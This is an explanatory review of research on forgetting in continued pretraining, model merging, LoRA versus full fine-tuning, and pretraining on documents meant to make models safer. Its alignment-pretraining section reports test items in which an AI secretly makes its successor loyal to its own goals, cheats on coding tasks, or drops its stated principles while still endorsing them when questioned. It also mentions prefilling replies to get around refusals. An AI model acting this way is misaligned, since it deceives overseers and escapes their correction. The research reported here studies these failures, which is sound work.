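*"Known before training" is accuracy minus estimated lucky guesses. The last row divides overall forgetting by it.*

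Harmon and colleagues call forgetting low when it is below 10% and moderate when it is between 10% and 20%. By that standard, overall forgetting was low in the code models and moderate in the mathematics model. "Low" is a fairly generous label, since the 7.6% of all questions that the 7B code model forgot is about an eighth of what it had known.

Average accuracy doesn't show most of these gains and losses. After correction for guessing, the 7B code model's accuracy fell by less than 3 points, from 60.4% before training to 57.6% after it, but the model lost 7.6% of the answers and gained 6.2%.

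The paper reports that larger models forget less. In the overall figures, this holds only at 32B, because forgetting rises slightly from 3B to 14B. But larger models also started with more ability, and as a share of that ability, the loss falls from 13% to 9% as size increases. This may be partly because Hui and colleagues trained every size on the same 5.5 trillion tokens, which gave the small models far more new text per weight.

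No single subject accounts for the code models' losses. Some categories also contain few tests, which makes their scores erratic. Forgetting in general knowledge is 6.0% at 7B, 13.7% at 14B and 3.8% at 32B. The "Culture" category has only two tasks, judging statements about sports and recommending films.

Gains outside the specialists' own domains were small. In liberal arts, which covers subjects such as history, law and philosophy, the code models gained 2.0% to 2.3%. The mathematics model gained 1.6% there and lost 20.0%, and its estimated knowledge fell from 74.2% to 49.5%. It was trained on about a fifth as much new text as the code model of the same size, which lost only 7.0%, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. A narrower mixture of data might, though nobody has trained two versions that differ only in their data mixture. The mathematics model was also limited to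 4,096 tokens per test, compared with 32,768 for the others.

More surprisingly, its estimated knowledge of mathematics fell from 47.3% to 43.1% on multiple-choice questions and from 12.8% to 10.3% on problems with written answers, many of them from competitions. Training on a trillion tokens of mathematics is unlikely to have made the model worse at the subject. The chat version that Alibaba built from it scored 31.7% on the written problems. Some of that improvement may have come from the extra training, but the base version probably also had ability that the test failed to bring out.

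### Answers buried in code

The prompt can greatly change how much a model appears to have forgotten. For the results above, Harmon and colleagues first showed each base model a few worked examples to teach it the answer format. When they instead used the plain chat-style prompt they gave to instruction-tuned models, the code and mathematics models seemed to have forgotten much more.

Reading the replies showed that most of the difference came from how the code models formatted their answers. When asked who was the president of the US, a code model might respond and then add a block of code, often with answers embedded in it. In other cases, code-trained models assigned the correct answer to a variable and printed it. A program looking for a line such as "Answer: B" would mark such a reply wrong.

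The model still had the knowledge but had become worse at following instructions about format. This is a real loss for users, even if the model could answer correctly after seeing a few examples. Although Qwen2.5 is a base model, it could apparently handle such prompts better before continued pretraining on code.

Harmon and colleagues also used a second model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract the answers from the replies. This mainly corrected a few extreme results and left the trends unchanged. The chat version of Qwen2.5-Math remained an outlier. It had lost 21.4% compared with the base version, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

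### Merging a specialist with its starting model

Harmon and colleagues concluded that merging a specialist with its starting model did not reliably reduce forgetting. Merging takes little compute and moves the specialist's weights part of the way back to those of the starting model. They averaged the two sets of weights, giving the starting model a share α and the specialist the rest, and tested α = 0.2 and 0.8 on three models with 7 billion weights each. For the code model, they also tried blending the weights along an arc (SLERP).

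The worst case was OpenThinker3, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5's chat version. Its merged versions lost 26.0% and 33.5% of answers relative to the chat model. They often repeated words or phrases until the reply ended without an answer. With the code model, all four merges had less knowledge overall than the starting model, and the two SLERP versions had the least.

OpenThinker, an earlier reasoning model from the same project, gave a much better result. The table shows estimated knowledge on MMLU questions for the chat model OpenThinker came from, OpenThinker itself, and a merge with 80% of the chat model's weights.

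| MMLU subjects | Chat model | OpenThinker | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal arts | 73.0 | 59.2 | 73.3 |
| Mathematics | 65.3 | 72.1 | 70.1 |

Merging worked as intended on these questions, recovering all of the loss in liberal arts and keeping about 70% of the gain in mathematics. However, Harmon and colleagues describe the overall improvement as marginal, and they did not report how the merged model did on the harder written problems that reasoning models are meant for.

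The difference may come from how far each model moved from its starting weights. Harmon and colleagues measured this distance by dividing the size of the weight change by the size of the starting weights. The ratio was 1.8% for OpenThinker, just above 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for the code model. OpenThinker3 moved 11 times as far as OpenThinker, so the squared-distance bound for merged models allows over 120 times the damage if the loss curves equally sharply in both cases.

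Three models are too few to establish this, and the evidence from the code model is doubtful. The starting scores listed for its merge match those of Qwen2.5-Coder and its chat version in almost every category, not those of Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Harmon and colleagues may therefore have merged a different pair than they name, in which case the 87% might not apply to it. They also tested only simple blends of two models. Methods such as TIES, which drop part of the weight difference before merging, might do better.

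### Why the losses were milder than in earlier studies

Researchers have known since the 1980s that a neural network trained on one task after another can lose much of what it learned first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found far less of it in language models than most earlier papers did. They attribute this to differences between the usual experiments and how developers train models.

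The data mixture is probably the main reason for that gap. Hui and colleagues' code-only version shows how much general ability the model would have lost with a less careful mixture. Harmon and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning models, where training on mathematics or code alone usually caused more forgetting than training on mixed data. OpenMath2, a model with 8 billion weights fine-tuned on mathematics, lost correct answers on 28.8% of all questions, more than half of those its starting model had answered correctly. OpenThinker3, trained on a broader mixture, lost them on 8.4%. These models also differ in other ways, and some of the narrow models' losses were again formatting errors, such as a code model answering with a number when the question asked for a letter.

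The starting model may also matter. Li and Lee used a Llama 2 model, and Harmon and colleagues cite Yıldız and colleagues (2024), who found that most models kept improving under continued pretraining and only Llama 2 models got worse.

The contrast with Li and Lee is also smaller than it looks, because the damage they found was mostly outside multiple-choice knowledge. Harmon and colleagues left safety and truthfulness out of every comparison involving a base model, since worked examples in the prompt would influence the behaviour they wanted to measure. Their results for Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math therefore can't show whether continued pretraining makes a model less safe. (Other researchers have since tried adding safety to these specialists by weight arithmetic.)

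*CapTrack* (2026) also found that knowledge tests capture only part of the change. It examined models with up to 80 billion weights after several kinds of further training, and found pronounced changes in robustness and default behaviour as well as losses of knowledge. Instruction fine-tuning caused the largest relative change. Training on preferences between replies could partly restore lost abilities, but no remedy worked for every model.

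## Continued pretraining meant to improve safety and factuality

Continued pretraining on Chinese text made Li and Lee's chat model less truthful and more toxic, but they hadn't chosen that text for its effect on safety. Other researchers have written or selected raw text to make a model behave better. Most of them add it before instruction tuning, hoping it will influence what the model learns from the tuning.

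### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text makes a model more likely to behave that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality text, a stage often called midtraining.

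One version of the training data left out every document that a keyword filter flagged as about AI, around 9% of the web text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. Other versions kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, which made up about 1% of the data, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision and acts either well or badly.

Their test has 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option on these questions.

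| Version | Base model | After later training | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good behaviour, continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
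| Bad behaviour, continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

*"Later training" is instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then training on preferences between replies. The safety prompt tells the model that it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.*

Random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary base model had only a slight preference for the good option. Training on documents about good behaviour made that preference strong, and most of the effect remained after later training. Removing text about AI from the training data helped much less.

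Spreading the documents about bad behaviour throughout training made the base model slightly worse, but after later training that model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. When they added the same kind of document at the end, the harm persisted.

Adding documents about good behaviour throughout training also lowered the rate on the 1,503 questions without matching documents, from 40% to 6% in the base model and from 29% to 10% after later training, so the models had not simply memorised answers. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format. Fiction about kindly AI characters worked far less well, and Tice and colleagues think the main documents may have done better largely because they resembled the test.

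The ordinary model was also a weak baseline. OLMo 2 7B, a chat model of similar size from another developer, chose the bad option 17.3% of the time, or 7.7% with the safety prompt. Better conventional training may therefore achieve about as much on this test as training on the special documents did.

### Adding the documents only at the end

The continued-pretraining runs in the table started from the finished ordinary base model. Tice and colleagues trained it on one billion more tokens, half from invented documents and half from midtraining text, before instruction tuning. After later training, this model showed about nine tenths of the reduction seen in the model trained with documents throughout, using about a tenth as many document tokens. With the safety prompt, the two models scored almost the same.

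Without the safety prompt, spreading the same amount of documents through midtraining achieved only half the reduction. The documents may work better when concentrated at the end, but each condition had only one training run, so the difference could be due to chance.

Later training also undid part of the benefit, raising the continued-pretraining model's rate from 0.9% to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a data mismatch, since their documents covered deception and power-seeking while the safety examples in later training mostly covered toxicity and dangerous requests.

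In this study, instruction tuning came after the continued pretraining, whereas Li and Lee continued pretraining a finished chat model. The result therefore doesn't show whether the same documents would improve a chat model without damaging its instruction following or refusals.

### The cost in other abilities

Tice and colleagues tested the models' other abilities after instruction and preference training. The average score covers ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, PIQA, which consists of questions about everyday physical situations, and two other tests.

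| Documents about good behaviour | Average | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 53 | 62 | 35 | 85 | 66 |
| Throughout | 45 | 51 | 62 | 30 | 74 | 55 |
| Midtraining only | 47 | 47 | 62 | 37 | 83 | 58 |
| Continued pretraining | 47 | 47 | 61 | 36 | 83 | 63 |

The average fell by 2 to 4 points. Instruction following hardly changed, but some reasoning scores fell sharply when the documents were present throughout.

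The documents may not have caused all of that loss, because adding them throughout training also changed the order of the ordinary text, which can shift scores by itself. Tice and colleagues could not separate the two effects, because that would have meant repeating runs that cost about $35,000 each.

Reshuffling can't explain the losses after continued pretraining, because the model given that training started from the ordinary model's finished weights. Its MMLU score fell by 6 points, although Tice and colleagues describe MMLU as largely consistent. But late training doesn't seem to cause this loss regularly. The same procedure gave an MMLU score of 52 with documents about bad behaviour, and also with documents about good behaviour when the starting model had been trained without text about AI.

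### Explaining harmful text instead of removing it

Other experiments also suggest that removing bad examples is not enough to make a model safe. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They began with safe text only, then at different points added refusals and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. The base model that never saw this material was the least safe in ordinary text generation. Adding it after 20% or 60% of training usually worked best, and average ability scores varied by less than 2 points. Models that started earlier saw more safety text but were not consistently safer, so timing probably mattered too.

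Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, give a reason why safe text can still teach unsafe behaviour. They trained tiny models on facts about an invented medical world. A sentence such as "drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, but a model can reverse it to tell someone how to cause heart failure. The researchers removed all text that stated such facts in the harmful direction. When they wrote the start of the model's reply, a common way around refusals, it still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time.

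Removing every mention of a harmful outcome from the training text brought the rate of harmful answers close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Inserting a safety label after each passage and training the model to write such labels itself worked better, with a harmful answer rate of 7.6% and 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions.

### Rewarding better continuations

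Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, change the training goal as well as the text. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, works as follows:

1. Take a passage of raw text and set aside the next 128 tokens.
2. Have the model write its own continuations, up to 16 of them. The original continuation can also be a candidate, as can a version that another model has rewritten to be safer.
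3. Have a judge model score the candidates for quality and, depending on the aim, for safety or factuality.
4. Adjust the weights so that the best candidate becomes more likely and the worst less likely.

When the passage is already harmful, the model can learn to continue it harmlessly. Deleting the passage would remove this chance to practise.

Tan and colleagues adapted a Llama base model with 1.4 billion weights separately for each aim. They compared the results with ordinary continued pretraining.

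| Aim | Original | Ordinary continued pretraining | Self-Improving Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factuality | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

*Quality is how often the judge preferred the model's continuation to the original model's. Factuality and safety are averages over five sources of test questions or passages each.*

Average scores on standard ability tests rose slightly in all three cases, from 47.6 to between 49.1 and 50.8. Training for either safety or factuality did not improve the other, so a developer who wants to improve both has to reward both.

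The size of the quality and factuality gains is less certain, because GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, was the judge in both training and testing. The Llama model may partly have learned to produce text that this judge rates highly. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice versions, which need no judge: scores rose from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on another. For safety, a smaller judge chose the winning text during training, so training and testing overlapped less directly.

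Useless text can also get a high safety score. One variant, trained on its own continuations with no judge, collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols and scored 99.5 for safety. The successful safety model wrote much better text than the original, so collapse can't explain its safety gain. But on a set of unsafe requests its score rose only from 39.5 to 49.0, so about half of its replies were still unsafe.

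Tan and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that is closer to usual continued pretraining. They trained the model to predict the rewritten continuations, with no judge choosing between candidates. This raised safety to 86.5, achieving about two thirds of the full method's gain, while quality barely changed. Better text alone may therefore provide much of the safety improvement, although making that text requires a capable rewriter.

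They also trained models from scratch. Their method raised safety from 85.2 to 97.5, but even the best of these models won only 32.4% of quality comparisons against the existing Llama model on ordinary passages. The version trained normally from scratch won 1.3%, yet its safety score was higher than Llama's. These models are too weak for the experiment to show whether introducing the rewards from the beginning is better than adapting a finished base model.

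### Larger models and finished chat models

These are all small models, and the one direct attempt to use Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model had disappointing results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) trained a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 340 million tokens of the documents. The model was then trained to reason, without safety training that could obscure the documents' effect.

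On Tice and colleagues' questions, documents about good behaviour still helped, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, documents about bad behaviour usually helped about as much as those about good behaviour. On agentic tasks, such as impossible coding problems where the model might cheat, neither kind made a significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may make safety a more prominent concept for the model.

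Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) studied how such training fails in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They continued pretraining base models with 12 to 110 billion weights on an equal mix of ordinary text and documents about an invented shipping world. In this world, AI dispatchers assign crews to voyages by a fairness charter, regardless of cost. After instruction tuning, they trained a LoRA adapter on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

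When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the adapter training with 2% of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so questioning it only about its principles would not have revealed the change.

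The documents also did not reliably teach rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. With the documents, adherence to two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, on one artificial task.

Whether the benefit lasts seems to depend on the kind of later training. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python conversations, and the benefit remained. But when they fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice or similarly harmful data, all of them became broadly misaligned, including those trained on documents about good behaviour. Unrelated training can also remove the benefit if the original effect is weak. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training on 3,000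 documents made a model more compassionate towards animals, but that the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) as showing that training on documents about an AI's guiding principles can improve its behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks, and that the improvement can persist through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result therefore may not apply to every kind of document.

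There is even less evidence for finished chat models. Baines and colleagues trained a base model on the charter documents and added the weight difference to the public chat version of the same model. Adding these weights increased charter-following by 34% after supervised training on examples that fitted both motives. When they instead used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, charter-following differed by only 8%, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew.

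## LoRA compared with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics

When Li and Lee trained a chat model on Chinese text, LoRA kept most of the old behaviour at a low learning rate but lost it at a high one. They used only one small adapter, so their results don't show whether LoRA in general learns as much as full fine-tuning or forgets less. Biderman and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in "LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less", and later papers often start from that conclusion. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that both findings hold only under certain conditions.

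### The Llama 2 experiments

Biderman and colleagues adapted the base model Llama-2-7B to code and to mathematics, using raw text in some runs and instruction data in others. In each setting, they trained one model with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They applied the adapters to all the attention and feed-forward matrices. Even rank 256 is restrictive, since the adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has about 2.1 million parameters, an eighth as many as the full matrix.

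The "retained" score is the average on the three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, so a higher score means less forgetting. After 20 billion tokens of raw text, the results were:

| Method | HumanEval after code | Retained after code | GSM8K after mathematics | Retained after mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 61.8% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4% | 61.7% | 20.2% | 61.6% |
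| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6% | 62.6% | 16.3% | 62.7% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2% | 63.5% | 15.8% | 63.7% |

On code, LoRA learned more and forgot more with each increase in rank, and full fine-tuning learned and forgot the most. On mathematics, LoRA retained only slightly more than full fine-tuning. At rank 256 it retained no more, although it learned far less. The mathematical text came from web pages and was mostly English sentences, which may have helped every model keep its general abilities, much as the general text in Qwen2.5-Coder's training data did.

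LoRA came closer to matching full fine-tuning when trained on instruction data. On code, LoRA with rank 256 scored 49.8% after four passes through the data, and full fine-tuning scored 49.7% after eight. Lower ranks did worse, with 41.7% for rank 64 and 35.8% for rank 16 after four passes. On mathematics, the best scores were 63.4% for rank 256 and 64.2% for full fine-tuning, and rank 64 scored 62.4%.

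Biderman and colleagues also trained models on a broad mix of 326,000 examples, including conversations, mathematics problems and programming tasks. On this data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in conversational quality even at rank 16, within the margin of error. After two passes, full fine-tuning had a slightly higher retention score than LoRA, at 66.0% against 64.9% to 65.3%. After six passes, its score had fallen to 62.1%, below that of every LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning learned faster, so using the same number of passes for both methods can train the full model for longer than it needs.

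### A better exchange or only a smaller change

A model that changes very little will also forget very little. Testing whether LoRA gives a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting therefore requires comparing models that learned about the same amount. The next table pairs such models from the Llama 2 experiments. All the LoRA models have rank 256.

| Data | Method and amount of training | New skill | Retained |
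|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | Full, 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| | LoRA, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| Code instructions | Full, 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| | LoRA, 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Raw mathematics | Full, 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| | LoRA, 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
| Mathematics instructions | Full, 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| | LoRA, 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |

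On raw code, LoRA retained seven points more than full fine-tuning, mostly because it learned less. At equal HumanEval scores, its advantage shrinks to 1.8 points, and LoRA needed five times as much data to reach that score. On raw mathematics, full fine-tuning did better on both mathematics and retention with a quarter of the data LoRA used. On mathematics instructions, the two methods were close, though other comparisons favour LoRA. For example, LoRA at rank 64 after four passes through the data beat full fine-tuning after one pass on both scores. Each condition had a single training run, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

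Code instructions are the exception, with a gap of 18.5 points between LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same level of skill. Biderman and colleagues cautiously concluded that LoRA can offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, and full fine-tuning a better one for mathematics. The learning rate may be part of the reason. In their tuning runs, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning, judged only by the new skill, was five times as high on code as on mathematics. Two other rates came within 10% of the top score on code. If one of those was lower, the model might have forgotten much less while scoring only slightly lower on HumanEval.

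### When an adapter runs out of room

In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab studied when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. The lab trained newer models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, on one dataset of general instructions and one of written-out reasoning. It used LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each. It measured prediction error on text instead of test scores, which gave smoother curves. It did not measure forgetting, so its conclusion that LoRA can be used "without regret" applies only to learning.

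With a high rank, LoRA's error fell along the same curve as full fine-tuning's. At lower ranks, it followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner it slowed. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that the adapter has too few parameters to store everything the model could learn from the data.

Earlier work on whole networks had suggested that a model can store about 2 bits of information per weight. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how much adapters can store. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. Adapters on a very small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared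 with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5.

These figures allow a rough check on the Llama 2 results. A rank-256 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger model, has 0.70 billion parameters and could store about 1.4 billion bits. A rank-16 adapter could store about 88 million. According to Thinking Machines Lab, memorising a typical dataset takes at most about 1 bit per token. At that rate, the two instruction sets, of 73 and 103 million tokens, are close to the limit for rank 16 and far below it for rank 256. The 20 billion tokens of raw code are about 14 times what rank 256 could hold. This agrees with the results, in which rank 256 kept up with full fine-tuning on instruction data but fell behind on raw text.

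The check is only rough, because learning to program doesn't require memorising every file. At 2 bits per weight, even all 7 billion weights of Llama 2 could store only 14 billion bits, yet full fine-tuning kept improving up to 20 billion tokens. Capacity also can't be the whole explanation for the gap on raw code, because the gap had already opened after 1 billion tokens, when by this count the adapter still had room. At that point, full fine-tuning scored 17.2% and rank 256 scored 14.3%.

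### Why reinforcement learning needs so little capacity

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is correct. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in this setting, even at rank 1. Its researchers had expected this result based on an argument from information theory.

In supervised training, the model learns to imitate every token of an example solution, so a solution of a few thousand tokens can supply a few thousand bits of information. In the simple kind of reinforcement learning used in these experiments, the update from one attempt is the direction in weight space that would make the attempt more likely, multiplied by how much better the attempt did than the average attempt at the same problem. The direction depends only on the model and what it wrote, so only the multiplier carries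 information about which answers are right. If the reward is either right or wrong, the multiplier carries about one bit.

Their training on a set of competition problems used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits.

A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 6 million bits, 19 times as many as it needs to learn. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 5.3 million bits to learn (10,400 training steps × 32 questions × 16 attempts). Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training too.

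The argument shows only that a rank-1 adapter has enough capacity, so the evidence that a rank-1 change can take the right form comes from the experiments. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B improved almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning, and all the models developed longer reasoning in which they checked their work and backtracked.

Tan, Du and Feng tested the information claim directly. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised learning and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. At the same accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples under supervised learning as under GRPO. In another test, they hid two-digit secrets in some of the answers. The adapter stored 92% of the secret bits under supervised learning and none under GRPO, where the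 model rarely guessed a secret and so never got a reward for one. However, a few bits can be enough to shift a model from one way of behaving to another, and rank-1 adapters can change a model's behavior as well as its mathematical ability.

### Learning rates, layers and batches

The best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times that for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab fitted a multiplier of 9.8 to experiments on 14 Llama and Qwen models, and suggests about 15 for runs of under roughly a hundred steps. Short runs need a higher multiplier because LoRA's matrix B starts at zero. Changes to the matrix A have almost no effect on the model while B is tiny, and more as B grows.

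Nobody has fully explained the factor of ten, and it depends on how the adapter is set up. In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) used mathematical analysis, backed by experiments, to explain why the best learning rate hardly depends on rank when the adapter's output is divided by the rank. If the output is instead multiplied by a constant, the best rate should fall with the square root of the rank, so the best rate at rank 256 should be a quarter of that at rank 16. LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at the same learning rate when this constant is 1, B starts with random values and A starts at zero, which reverses the usual initialization.

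Biderman and colleagues recommend a learning rate for LoRA about ten times that for full fine-tuning, and say that they searched for good rates for each method. But the settings they list for training Llama 2 on raw code give both methods the same rate, 0.00001. At rank 16, where they and Thinking Machines Lab scale LoRA's update by the same multiplier, this is a tenth of what the ten-times rule suggests. The rank-16 model may have learned little and forgotten little partly because its learning rate was too low. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues use a larger multiplier than Thinking Machines Lab, which makes up for some of the difference, so the effect is harder to judge. For raw mathematics, they gave LoRA four times the rate of full fine-tuning, and it still fell well behind.

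How much LoRA learns also depends on which layers it adapts. Thinking Machines Lab found that adapting only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had done, works less well than adapting the feed-forward (MLP) layers. Attention-only adapters of rank 256, with 0.25 billion parameters, did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, with 0.24 billion, so size doesn't explain the difference. Adding attention adapters to the MLP ones didn't help further. Biderman and colleagues had also found that most of the gain on code instructions came from the MLP layers.

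The storage measurements also favor MLP adapters. Tan, Du and Feng found that MLP adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of the same size in their small model, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B. This may be because an MLP adapter directly changes how the model processes a token, while an attention adapter acts through mixtures of earlier tokens. Results from attention-only adapters, such as Li and Lee's, may therefore understate what LoRA can learn.

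LoRA also performs worse relative to full fine-tuning when batches are large, meaning that many examples are processed before each update. In a test on 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap grew with batch size, and raising LoRA's rank did not help. Thinking Machines Lab considers this a minor problem in practice because both methods did best with small batches.

Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA that seem to learn more than the original. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, compared nine of them with plain LoRA on mathematics, code, common sense and instruction following. After they tuned the learning rate for each method, the best scores of all ten were within 1 to 2% of one another. They found such tuning in fewer than 30% of the 64 earlier papers they examined. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how comparing methods at a single learning rate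 can mislead. At a very low rate, one variant beat plain LoRA on GSM8K, 64.1% to 52.8%, but plain LoRA's best score across all learning rates was higher than that of most variants.

### Intruder dimensions

Two models with the same test scores can have weights that changed in quite different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, a paper later published at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, studied these changes with the singular value decomposition. This writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

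$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a strength σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The u's and v's are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. The parts with the largest singular values affect the matrix's output most.

Full fine-tuning mostly kept the strongest parts of each matrix, with small changes to their directions and strengths, while LoRA often added new strong parts. Shuttleworth and colleagues call a singular vector of the adapted matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. The cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Shuttleworth and colleagues usually checked only the ten strongest parts of each matrix.

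A vector can be unlike all the old vectors even though together they span the whole space. If it has an equal component along each of 4,096 old directions, its cosine with each is 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

Low rank makes intruders likely because the whole change has to fit into a few directions. Suppose an update has a total size of 4, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared strengths. Its strength in each direction is 0.1 if it is spread evenly over 1,600 directions, 1 if it is spread over 16, and 4 if it is all in one. A strong enough new direction will rank among the strongest in the matrix, while one with a strength of 0.1 will only slightly alter the existing directions. Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over many directions. Biderman and colleagues needed a rank of more than 1,500 to capture 90% of the variance of the change in one matrix of a model trained on raw code.

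Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had released. The LoRA models had intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, but a mathematics adapter of rank 2,048 had none. The fully fine-tuned models had almost none.

### How closely intruders track forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders matter by training RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used several learning rates and measured forgetting as the rise in the model's prediction error on text like its pretraining data. The number of intruders had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.971 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in the Llama 2 models. It was not significantly related to accuracy on the new task in either case.

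Higher learning rates and longer training could produce both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a finished model and tested the model again. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 as percentage changes.

| Training data and rank | Strength kept | Change in forgetting | Change in task accuracy |
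|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 256 | 30% | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| Mathematics, 256 | 50% | −25.2% | +1.8% |
| Mathematics, 16 | 30% | −46.5% | −15.0% |
| Mathematics, 16 | 70% | −28.2% | −2.7% |
| Code, 256 | 50% | −10.2% | −1.3% |
| Code, 16 | 50% | −24.4% | −0.6% |

Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse, so shrinking just any part of the matrix does not have the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting, but it leaves most of the forgetting unexplained, particularly on code. The results for the rank-16 mathematics model also show that an intruder can contribute to the new skill.

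Most LoRA models still forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, including RoBERTa models that matched their accuracy on the new task. But at high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. LoRA models with the scaling constant α fixed at 8 were as accurate as those with α set to twice the rank, but they had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. Thinking Machines Lab also kept α fixed and recommends high learning rates. Its settings work well for learning, but the lab did not measure forgetting, so they may not be good for retention.

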